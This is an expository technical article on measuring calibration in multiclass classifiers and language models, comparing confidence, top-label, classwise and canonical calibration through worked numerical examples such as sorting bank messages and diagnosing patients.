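# Multiclass calibration and log-ratio geometry: measuring overconfidence when a model chooses among many options

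## Probabilities over many options and what a right-or-wrong check leaves out

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated at 30 percent if it rains on about 30 percent of the days they gave a 30 percent chance of rain. The idea began in meteorology, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to classifiers (programs that assign each case to one of several categories) and to language models that answer questions, call tools or choose actions.

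A rain forecast covers two outcomes. A model that chooses among many options gives a probability to each of them, and calibration can then mean several different things. The usual check is whether the chosen option was right as often as its probability implied. Developers often don't publish even that. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

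### The prediction vector

Suppose a bank uses a model to sort messages into billing questions, password problems and fraud reports. For one message, the model gives 0.6 to billing, 0.3 to password and 0.1 to fraud. The list (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is a prediction vector. A prediction vector has one probability per option, none below zero, and the probabilities sum to 1. The option with the highest probability, here billing, is the top option, and its probability, 0.6, is the model's confidence.

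The possible prediction vectors for a given number of options form a shape called the simplex. For three options it is a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one option, and the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) lies nearest the billing corner, and closer to the password corner than to the third. With four options the simplex is a tetrahedron, and with more it is hard to picture, but the same rules apply.

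A neural network does not produce these probabilities directly. It first computes a raw score for each option, a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K options into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Each difference is a log-ratio, the logarithm of one option's probability divided by another's. Log-ratios define a distinct geometry on the simplex, the set of all possible probability vectors.

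### From rain forecasts to expected calibration error

Forecasts of a yes-or-no event are calibrated if, for every q, the event happens in a fraction q of the cases where the forecast probability was q. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, quote the UK Met Office's explanation to the public that a dry day after an 80 percent forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, but over many days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80 percent of them.

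Since forecasts rarely repeat exactly, a test has to group similar ones into bins. The same survey reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts this way. Rain followed eight of the fifteen forecasts between 40 and 49 percent, or 53 percent of them, so those forecasts were somewhat too low. A reliability diagram plots each bin's observed frequency against its forecast probability, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

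Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made the many-option version of this test popular. They replaced "it rained" with "the top option was right", which turns any classifier into a rain forecaster: one probability per case, and a yes or no afterwards. The requirement that the top option be right in a share q of the cases with confidence q is confidence calibration. To put a single number on the failures, they used expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort n cases into M bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin B_m by its number of cases:

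$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Silva Filho and colleagues work this through for thirty cases with three options and five bins, of which the lowest is empty.

| Confidence | Cases | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
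| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| above 0.8 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is (7 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.26 + 11 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05) / 30, or about 0.21. That figure depends heavily on the bins. The third row mixes five cases with confidence 0.7, four of them right, and six with confidence 0.8, only one of them right. If every distinct confidence value gets its own bin, the ECE of the same thirty predictions rises to 0.31. With so few cases, much of the increase may be noise, which is the usual drawback of narrow bins.

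Overconfidence ordinarily means confidence above accuracy. Averaged over the thirty cases, confidence is 0.62 and accuracy 0.43, an overconfidence of about 0.18. This is lower than the ECE because the bottom bin and the sparsely filled top bin were underconfident, and those errors offset the others in the averages. The offsetting can be large in practice. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence and accuracy of eleven models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded. Average confidence was 88 percent and average accuracy 79 percent. But on a task of guessing a person's age at death, the models were overconfident only when the question was hard. When the guess had to fall within one year, their confidence was 34 percent and the true chance was under 10 percent. When it had to fall within twenty years, they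 were underconfident, with 80.5 percent confidence and a true chance of 92 percent.

### Why a calibrated forecast can be useless

Dawid (1982) points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated. If it rains on 30 percent of days and the forecast is always 30 percent, ECE is zero, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model that gives every message to a bank the same probability vector, equal to the overall shares of billing, password and fraud messages, has no calibration error but doesn't help sort them.

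Scores that compare each prediction with what happened penalise this. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one that adds up the squared differences between the prediction vector and the outcome, where the outcome y has a 1 for the true option and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

The Brier score runs from 0 for certainty in the true option to 2 for certainty in a false one, though many papers halve it for two-outcome problems. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier scored ten real forecasts from a period when it rained on three of ten occasions. They averaged 0.19. The best constant forecast, 0.3, would have scored 0.42.

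The other standard score, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true option. With natural logarithms, it is 0.51 if that probability was 0.6 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. It is infinite if the probability was zero, so one case in which the model confidently ruled out the true option can dominate an average over thousands of cases. Both scores are strictly proper, which means that only the vector of true probabilities achieves the lowest expected score.

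The average of such a score splits into two parts. Calibration loss measures how far the predictions are from the observed outcome frequencies. Refinement loss is what would remain if every prediction were corrected to match those frequencies. It arises because the model gave the same probability vector to cases that turned out differently. Brier's constant forecast has zero calibration loss, so all of its 0.42 is refinement loss. In a ten-case example with three options, Silva Filho and colleagues divide a mean Brier score of 0.71 into 0.19 for calibration and 0.52 for refinement, so correcting the probabilities perfectly would have removed only about a quarter of the loss.

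Developers usually train classifiers on log loss, and the resulting models can be overconfident even though log loss is a strictly proper score. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all of its training cases correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence in them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, they found a stretch of training in which the network's error rate on new photographs fell from 29 to 27 percent while its log loss on them got worse, because its confidence had become less accurate.

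### Getting a vector out of a language model

A classifier has one output per option, whereas a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers have three main ways to turn these token probabilities into a prediction vector.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read the model's probabilities for the option letters. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026), the prompt ends with "Answer: Option (", so the next token should be a letter, and the researchers add up the probabilities of all tokens that could stand for the same letter. Some probability usually goes to tokens that are not letters. If A, B and C get 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, other tokens get the remaining 0.20, and dividing each letter's probability by 0.80 rescales the three to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *What Single-Prompt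 Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both the raw and the rescaled probability as measures of confidence, and for A in this example they differ by twelve percentage points.

The probabilities of the answer letters are a poor guide after the model has reasoned in writing. A model that has just written that the answer must be C will give the letter C a probability near 1, even if the reasoning is poor. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows that on 200 visual mathematics problems, one further round of reasoning with the earlier answer still in view raised the probability of the answer almost to 1 without making the model more accurate. Token probabilities may also be unavailable. Michael and colleagues could get none for OpenAI's o3, and only those of the five most likely tokens for GPT-4o. They entered a zero for any option missing from the five. This hardly affects the confidence, but it would make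 the log loss infinite if the missing option were the correct one.

A second method is to ask the models to write down a probability for every option. Michael and colleagues did this, rescaling the numbers when they did not sum to 1. The method works with any model that can follow the instruction, but the numbers are coarse. In the lifespan task, 91 percent of the figures from models without a reasoning mode were multiples of five percent. This rounding matters little for the top option, but it removes the difference between 1 and 4 percent, which may be what matters most for an unlikely but dangerous option.

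One can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If twelve of twenty answers are A, six are B and two are C, the probabilities are again (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, are remarkably well calibrated by this measure on open-ended questions when answers with the same meaning are counted together. The method takes twenty runs instead of one, and an option that never comes up gets a probability of zero. A model can also repeat the same mistake in all twenty runs, so agreement among its answers doesn't show that they are correct.

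These readings can differ for the same answer, and even one method gives different results under different prompts. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text in front of them when reading the token probabilities. The average probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE. A claim that a language model is overconfident therefore means little without the prompt and the method used to read its confidence.

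### Abstaining, deferring and the options below the top

People want these probabilities mainly to decide when not to rely on the model. To abstain is to give no answer and accept a known consequence, such as a delay or an unsorted message. To defer is to pass the case to a person or another system, whose errors then count too. Guo and colleagues proposed deferral for medical diagnosis, writing that a network with low confidence should hand control to human doctors. Whether this helps depends on how good the doctors are at the case in question, which the model's confidence doesn't measure.

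For one message to the bank, the model gives probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for billing, a password problem and a fraud report. For another, it gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Billing is the top option in both, with confidence 0.6, so they fall into the same bin and contribute to ECE in the same way. In the triangle, all vectors that give billing 0.6 form a line segment from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.4), and a right-or-wrong check doesn't distinguish between them. The Brier score and log loss do distinguish between the two vectors when billing is wrong. If the message was a fraud report, the log loss is 2.30 for the first vector and 1.20 for the second.

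If all mistakes are equally bad, the lost information doesn't affect whether the model should abstain, because answering "billing" is wrong with probability 0.4 either way. Now suppose the loss is 10 for a missed fraud report, 1 for a missed password problem, and 2 for abstaining. With the first vector, answering "billing" has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.3, which is less than 2, so the bank should let the model answer. With the second, the expected loss is 3.1, so the model should abstain. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives this as a reason to consider the whole vector in safety-critical work, where an unlikely outcome may have severe consequences.

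Even when all mistakes are equally bad, whether the model should defer to a person can depend on the probabilities it gives to the options below its top choice. Suppose a clerk correctly sorts 70 percent of billing questions, 90 percent of password problems and only 10 percent of fraud reports. On messages like the first, the clerk will be right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70, which is higher than the model's 0.60. On messages like the second, the clerk will be right with probability 0.54, which is lower than the model's 0.60, so the bank should keep the model's answer.

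Suppose the model gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to a thousand messages, of which 600 are about billing, 100 about passwords and 300 about fraud. Its confidence in its top choice, 0.6, matches its accuracy, so its ECE is zero. The bank trusts these probabilities and passes all thousand messages to the clerk, who sorts 540 correctly. The model would have sorted 600 correctly. On another thousand messages, the model gives (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) and is right 900 times; of the rest, 70 are about passwords and 30 about fraud. The model is overconfident by seven percentage points, but this does the bank no harm, because it would still neither abstain nor defer if it knew the true shares.

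## Confidence, top-label and classwise calibration

The model's ECE was zero on the thousand bank messages where it predicted (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the true shares were (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Other forms of calibration expose errors that ECE misses because they group the same cases differently or count something other than correct top predictions.

### Three definitions and the yes-or-no checks behind them

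Let X be a case and Y its true option. The model gives option k the probability p_k(X). Its top option is c(X) and its confidence is h(X). Confidence calibration requires that, for every value q that occurs,

$$P(Y = c(X) \mid h(X) = q) = q$$

where the vertical bar means "among the cases in which". Top-label calibration makes the same demand of each top option separately, so for every k and q,

$$P(Y = k \mid c(X) = k,\; h(X) = q) = q$$

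Classwise calibration concerns every option, whether or not it came top:

$$P(Y = k \mid p_k(X) = q) = q$$

For the bank, top-label calibration means that among messages the model labels "billing" with confidence 0.6, 60 percent are about billing. Classwise calibration also covers messages where the model gives billing a probability of 0.3 and ranks another option first. Billing must be the correct label for 30 percent of those messages.

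Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, observe that all three definitions reduce to checks on yes-or-no forecasts, which they call a multiclass-to-binary reduction. For example, a message might have the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for billing, password and fraud, and turn out to be a fraud report. Confidence calibration uses one forecast from this message, a 0.6 chance that the top option is right, and the outcome is no. Top-label calibration uses the same forecast and outcome but puts them in a separate list for billing. Classwise calibration uses three forecasts: 0.6 for billing (outcome no), 0.3 for password (no) and 0.1 for fraud (yes). An analyst can test each list in the same way as other yes-or-no forecasts, such as forecasts of rain.

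An analyst can also use these lists to recalibrate a model, which means adjusting its probabilities with a map fitted on held-out labelled cases. The analyst builds the lists from those cases and applies any two-outcome calibration method to each list. The simplest method, histogram binning, replaces every probability in a bin with the share of yes outcomes in that bin.

Gupta and Ramdas's framework also covers checks that include lower-ranked options. Top-K-confidence calibration has a separate list for each rank, from the highest probability down to the K-th highest. Top-K-label calibration splits each list by which option holds that rank.

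| Notion | What the cases in a group have in common | What must happen in a share q of them |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | highest probability is q | the top option is true |
| Top-label | highest probability is q, and the same top option | the top option is true |
| Classwise | option k has probability q | option k is true |
| Top-K-confidence | probability at rank r is q, for each r up to K | the option at rank r is true |
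| Top-K-label | probability at rank r is q, and the same option there | the option at rank r is true |

Canonical calibration, which groups cases by the whole vector, does not reduce to lists of this kind.

The lower ranks matter when a model offers a shortlist. *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* (2020) defines calibration "within the top r" for this purpose. If the bank shows a clerk the two most likely subjects of a message, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the true subject should be one of them in 90 percent of such cases.

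### Two patients with the same confidence

Gupta and Ramdas argue that confidence calibration gives the wrong assurance to the person who receives a prediction. In their example, a model tells each patient which disease they most likely have, always with confidence 0.6. It tells half the patients, those of type a, that they have disease 1, and it is right for 20 percent of them. It tells the other half, those of type b, that they have disease 2, and it is always right.

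Over all patients, the accuracy is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, which equals the confidence. The confidence error is therefore zero. The top-label error averages the gaps within each predicted disease:

$$0.5 \times |0.2 - 0.6| + 0.5 \times |1.0 - 0.6| = 0.4$$

The model is badly overconfident about disease 1 and equally underconfident about disease 2, and no patient gets a probability close to correct. Pooling the two groups before measuring the gap lets these errors cancel. Pooling can never increase the error, so a model's confidence error is at most its top-label error.

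A patient told "disease 1, with probability 0.6" wants to know what fraction of patients given the same prediction have disease 1. Confidence calibration guarantees only that, among all patients given a confidence of 0.6 for any disease, 60 percent have the disease the model named for them. Gupta and Ramdas see no reason to ignore the named option when checking calibration, since a model always reports it along with the confidence.

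Gupta and Ramdas's principle also implies that if a patient sees the whole vector, patients should be grouped by the whole vector, which is canonical calibration. They don't go that far because they consider canonical calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five options, so top-label calibration is a practical compromise.

Checking more ranks does not help if the test still ignores which option holds each rank. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) defines a test that checks the k highest probabilities together, grouping cases by their sorted values. Suppose there are only two diseases and every patient's sorted vector is (0.6, 0.4). The second-ranked disease is correct for 80 percent of type a patients and none of type b. The model passes because the overall rate is 40 percent, which matches the predicted 0.4.

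Gupta and Ramdas found a milder form of the problem in four real image classifiers, now long superseded. On CIFAR-10, the ten-category counterpart of CIFAR-100, the classifiers' top-label error was often two to three times their confidence error. When one of them, ResNet-50, gave a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, its average confidence was 0.545 and its accuracy was almost exactly the same. But within that bin, accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one category and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

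Those two figures probably rest on few images. Nearly 92 percent of the 10,000 test images had a confidence above 0.9, so the lower bins average only about ten images per predicted category. Splitting the data this finely also inflates the top-label error, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy no longer cancel across categories. A finding from the top bin is more reliable. The network's confidence there was off by about 0.01 overall but by about 0.05 for one category, which it predicted for roughly 800 images.

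Rare options are most at risk of miscalibration because common ones dominate any pooled average. Gupta and Ramdas also tested a random forest, which combines many decision trees, using data on seven types of forest cover. The most common type was about a hundred times as frequent as the rarest. The classifier was about 95 percent accurate and underconfident for every type, but its calibration error was much larger for the rare types than for the common ones. Recalibrating each predicted type separately made the errors fairly even across types.

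### One name, two meanings

Other researchers used "top-label calibration" to mean confidence calibration before Gupta and Ramdas gave the term its present meaning. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) defines a "top-label calibration error" that pools all the top options, so the two-patient model would score zero on it. Lane also uses "top-label" in this older sense, as do Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *h-calibration*.

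Other terms also vary between papers. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call Gupta and Ramdas's notion "class-wise confidence calibration" and call canonical calibration "auto-calibration". Kumar and colleagues use "marginal calibration" to mean classwise calibration, while Resin and colleagues use it for the much weaker condition that the average probability of each option equals its overall frequency.

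The formula identifies the type of calibration more reliably than the name does. In confidence calibration, only the confidence appears to the right of the vertical bar, while in top-label calibration the predicted option appears there too. Verbal definitions can also mislead. Silva Filho and colleagues describe confidence calibration as a property of the cases "being predicted this class", which suggests top-label calibration, but their formula conditions on the confidence alone.

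### What classwise calibration adds

Confidence calibration and top-label calibration constrain only the highest predicted probability. Kumar and colleagues give a hypothetical diagnosis with a 50 percent chance of a benign tumour and a 10 percent chance of an aggressive cancer. Neither criterion requires the 10 percent to be calibrated.

The usual summary of classwise errors averages them over all K options:

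$$\text{classwise-ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} E\,\bigl|P(Y = k \mid p_k(X)) - p_k(X)\bigr|$$

For the thousand bank messages, the gaps are 0 for billing, 0.2 for password and 0.2 for fraud, so the classwise error is about 0.13. The confidence error and the top-label error are both zero.

This average is hard to compare between problems with different numbers of options. The predicted probabilities and the true shares each sum to 1, so the gaps add up to at most 2 and their average is at most 2/K. With a thousand options, the largest possible classwise error is 0.002. The bank's two gaps of 0.2 would average 0.0004 if the other 998 options had no error. Kumar and colleagues allow a different weight for each option, so a bank could count errors about fraud more heavily than errors about passwords.

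A small difference in average error can also be misleading. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) compares temperature scaling, which recalibrates a model by dividing all its logits by one fitted number, with a more flexible method. On one model, the two methods' classwise errors differed by only about 3 percent. A statistical test firmly rejected classwise calibration for temperature scaling (p < 0.0001), but the evidence against the flexible method was much weaker (p = 0.016).

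Which of two recalibration methods does better can depend on the type of calibration measured. Vector scaling, for example, adjusts each option's logit separately. Kumar and colleagues cite results in which it did worse than temperature scaling on confidence calibration but better on the probabilities of individual options.

### Cat or dog

A model can be classwise calibrated even if the sum of two of its class probabilities is miscalibrated. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, describe an image classifier whose only animal categories are cat and dog. Someone who wants to know whether a picture shows an animal would naturally add those two probabilities, but the total may be miscalibrated even when each one is calibrated.

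Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum give no numbers, so the numbers here come from an example that Resin and colleagues constructed for another purpose. Suppose the four options are cat, dog, car and ship, and the model assigns each of the following vectors to a quarter of the pictures.

| Prediction (cat, dog, car, ship) | True shares | Predicted animal | True animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
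| (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The top option is right 40 percent of the time, whichever option it is, so the model is calibrated in both the confidence and top-label senses. It is also classwise calibrated. For instance, the cases where it gives cat a probability of 0.2 fall into three equally common groups, in which the true shares of cats are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, for an average of 0.2. The same holds for the other options. If ties for second place are broken at random, the model also passes every top-K-label check.

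The animal probabilities are nevertheless worthless. A program that keeps pictures with an animal probability above one half would keep half of them, but the kept and discarded pictures would contain the same share of animals. None of the checks detects this because each tests one probability at a time, while the errors are in how the probabilities vary together. In the first group, for example, the true share of cars is twice the predicted share, and the true shares of dogs and ships are correspondingly lower than predicted.

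Gopalan and colleagues call guarantees like these fragile because they can fail when someone uses the predictions for another task. To fix this, they propose requiring calibration for the total probability of every subset of options, in a smoothed form that keeps the computation manageable.

### Which notion implies which

Resin and colleagues show that canonical calibration implies all the other kinds. Top-label calibration implies confidence calibration, because if predictions made with confidence q are right in a share q of cases for each top option, they are also right in a share q of cases when all top options are pooled. No other implication holds among confidence, top-label and classwise calibration.

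The bank messages show that top-label calibration does not imply classwise calibration. In a more troubling case from Resin and colleagues, the model gives every message the vector (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), while the true shares are 0.4 for billing, 0.5 for password and 0.1 for fraud. The model always answers "billing" with confidence 0.4 and is right 40 percent of the time, so it is both confidence-calibrated and top-label calibrated. But always answering "password" would have been right 50 percent of the time. A correct confidence therefore does not show that the model chose the best option.

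Papers disagree about whether classwise calibration implies confidence calibration. Lane calls classwise calibration "more restrictive", arguing that overestimates for one option cannot cancel underestimates for another. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes confidence calibration as the weakest notion, which suggests the same order. In *h-calibration*, Huang and colleagues write that confidence and classwise calibration are both weaker than canonical calibration, "the latter being a sufficient but not necessary condition for the former". This is correct if "the latter" means canonical calibration, but wrong if it means classwise calibration.

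Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote to their survey. It has forty cases in four groups of ten.

| Prediction vector | True options in ten cases | Confidence | Times the top option is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 5, 5, 0 | 0.6 | 5 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 | 0.6 | 7 |

The first option gets a probability of 0.4 in twenty cases and is correct in 3 + 5 = 8 of them, or 40 percent. Every other predicted probability also matches its observed frequency, so the model has classwise calibration. But its confidence is 0.4 in the first two groups, and its top choice is correct in only 4 + 3 = 7 of those twenty cases, or 35 percent.

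Lane is right that errors about different options cannot cancel in a classwise check, but errors about the same option can. Here the first option is correct less often than predicted when the model ranks it highest, and more often than predicted when the model ranks it second. The classwise check combines these cases, while the confidence check includes only those where the option is ranked highest.

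Silva Filho and colleagues call such cases rare. A model with classwise calibration can fail the confidence check only where its confidence is 0.5 or less, because an option with more than half of the probability is always the top option. For any q above 0.5, the inputs for which the model gives option k probability q are therefore exactly those where k is the top option with confidence q, so the classwise and top-label requirements coincide. Confidence of 0.5 or less is common when many options are plausible.

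With only two options, confidence is never below 0.5, and classwise, top-label and canonical calibration are equivalent. Resin and colleagues point out that confidence calibration is weaker, although Silva Filho and colleagues include it in the equivalence. Suppose a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, always with confidence 0.7, and is right in 60 percent of the "yes" cases and 80 percent of the "no" cases. Its confidence calibration error is zero, but its confidence is too high for "yes" and too low for "no".

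### The case for the weaker checks

Confidence calibration can be checked with one reliability diagram, while top-label and classwise calibration need at least one per option. Sometimes there is no choice among them, because some classifiers, as Lane notes, report only the probability of the most likely option. Theorists still work with the weaker notions too. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), for instance, builds its error measures on classwise and confidence calibration.

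*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) makes the strongest case for checking only the confidence in the predicted class. It treats recalibration as one yes-or-no problem, "Is the prediction correct?", and describes stronger notions as "both difficult and useless" for applications that need only one confidence value, such as refusing to answer when unsure. The difficulty is clear on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection with a thousand categories, where a held-out set of 25,000 images has only about 25 examples of each. A classwise correction must therefore be fitted to about 25 positive examples and 24,975 negative ones for each category, whereas the single correction can be fitted to all 25,000 images at once.

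"Useless" goes too far, since a user who knew the two patient groups' true accuracies might well refuse to answer for one group and not the other. But those accuracies have to be estimated from data, and Gupta and Ramdas's results show that recalibrating with too little data can increase the error. They used 5,000 held-out images and a method designed for top-label calibration, which recalibrates each predicted category separately. On CIFAR-10, this lowered ResNet-50's top-label error from 0.025 to 0.020. On CIFAR-100, where the same number of images had to cover a hundred categories with fifteen bins each, it raised the error from 0.118 to 0.143.

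Another problem with correcting options one at a time is that the results need not sum to 1. If the corrected probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, dividing by their total of 0.9 raises each by a ninth and can undo the correction. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Gupta and Ramdas report a classwise error of 0.0046 before recalibration, 0.0028 after correcting each category separately, and 0.0050 when they also rescaled the results to sum to 1. Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration Through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, instead build the rescaling into the fitting step. They report consistent improvements in log loss and ECE on text and image data.

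Resin and colleagues suggest a simple combination of checks, which they have not yet tried in practice. A single reliability diagram checks confidence calibration. A confusion matrix, which counts how often each true option occurs with each predicted one, shows whether the option the model picks is the most frequent true option in those cases. Comparing each option's average predicted probability with how often it occurs shows whether the model gives it about the right probability overall. For the thousand bank messages, the diagram and the matrix would show nothing wrong, but the averages would reveal that fraud is predicted at 10 percent and occurs at 30.

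## Canonical calibration and what a finite sample can verify

Canonical calibration applies to the whole prediction vector. Among all messages to which the bank's model gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60 percent must be about billing, 30 percent about passwords and 10 percent about fraud, and the same must hold for every other vector the model produces. Let f(X) be the prediction vector for case X, and write the outcome Y as a vector too, with a 1 for the true option and 0 elsewhere. The average of Y over a group of cases is then the list of true shares in that group, and the requirement is

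$$E[\,Y \mid f(X)\,] = f(X)$$

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) defines the calibration function, which maps each prediction vector to the true class shares among the cases that receive it. For the bank's thousand messages, this function maps (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). A model is canonically calibrated if the function leaves every prediction vector unchanged.

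A canonically calibrated model can still be uninformative. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that however cases are sorted into groups, a model that predicts the true class proportions of each case's group is canonically calibrated. The sorting rule can be as crude as grouping messages by length.

### Lenses

Estimating the whole calibration function takes a lot of data, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest examining one aspect at a time through a "lens". A lens replaces the true option with a simpler outcome, and the prediction vector with the forecast it implies for that outcome. One lens merges options into fixed groups, such as "fraud" and "anything else". If fraud is the third option, this turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into a 10 percent forecast of fraud. Another lens keeps only the top two ranks, so the outcome is "the top option", "the second option" or "neither", and the forecast is the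 pair (0.6, 0.3). Keeping only the top rank gives confidence calibration.

A canonically calibrated model is calibrated under every lens, but being calibrated under many lenses doesn't guarantee canonical calibration. With lenses, reliability diagrams can also be drawn for problems with many options. Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into three groups, so each prediction was a point in a triangle. They divided the triangle into 25 or 100 cells and drew an arrow in each cell from the average prediction to the observed shares of the three groups. Four groups would require a tetrahedron, and with more than four the full vector can't be shown.

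### Six cases that pass the weaker checks

Suppose a model with three options meets six kinds of case, all equally common.

| Case | Prediction | True shares | True minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) | (0, +0.15, −0.15) |
| 2 | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | none |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) | (0.35, 0.50, 0.15) | (−0.15, +0.15, 0) |
| 4 | (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) | (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) | (0, −0.15, +0.15) |
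| 5 | (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) | (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) | none |
| 6 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.65, 0.10, 0.25) | (+0.15, −0.15, 0) |

The first option always has the highest probability. When that probability is 0.55 (cases 1 and 2) or 0.45 (cases 4 and 5), the option is correct exactly that often. When it is 0.50, the option is correct 35 percent of the time in case 3 and 65 percent of the time in case 6, which averages to 50 percent. The model is therefore top-label calibrated, and so confidence calibrated.

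For classwise calibration, the predictions for the other two options must also be calibrated. The second option gets 0.25 in cases 1 and 6, where its true shares are 0.40 and 0.10, and 0.35 in cases 3 and 4, where they are 0.50 and 0.20. These shares average 0.25 and 0.35, as predicted. The third option gets 0.20 in cases 1 and 4, where its true shares of 0.05 and 0.35 average 0.20. All other probabilities for these two options are exact. The model is therefore classwise calibrated, yet its probability vector is wrong in four of the six cases. In case 3 it even ranks the wrong option first, since the second option is true half the time and the first only 35 percent of the time. Whether these errors harm the user depends on the decision, for example whether the case can go to a person who is better at some options than at others.

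In each wrong case the absolute gaps add up to 0.30. Averaged over all six, the canonical version of ECE is 0.20.

Merging options doesn't reveal the problem. With three options, the probabilities of any two add up to one minus the third, so a model that passes the classwise check passes for every group of options. (This doesn't hold with four options, as the cat-or-dog example showed.) The lens that uses the top two probabilities together does reveal the problem, but only because all six pairs happen to be different. In a similar example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, the predictions are the six orderings of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the errors cancel under this lens, as they did for the two diseases.

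An analyst who knew that the model only produces these six vectors could count the outcomes for each. About 200 labelled cases would usually be enough to detect the miscalibration, by an ordinary chi-squared calculation. Canonical calibration is hard to check because real models produce far more than six vectors.

### How many vectors there are

Rounding every probability to a multiple of 0.1 leaves 66 possible vectors with three options, 1,001 with five, and 92,378 with ten. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so if the predictions were spread evenly, about nine in ten of the ten-option vectors would never occur. With hundreds of options, steps of 0.1 are also too coarse, because a model may give most options less than 0.05, and those probabilities would all round to zero. Keeping a vector's total rounding error small requires a finer grid as options are added, and the number of possible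 vectors then grows exponentially.

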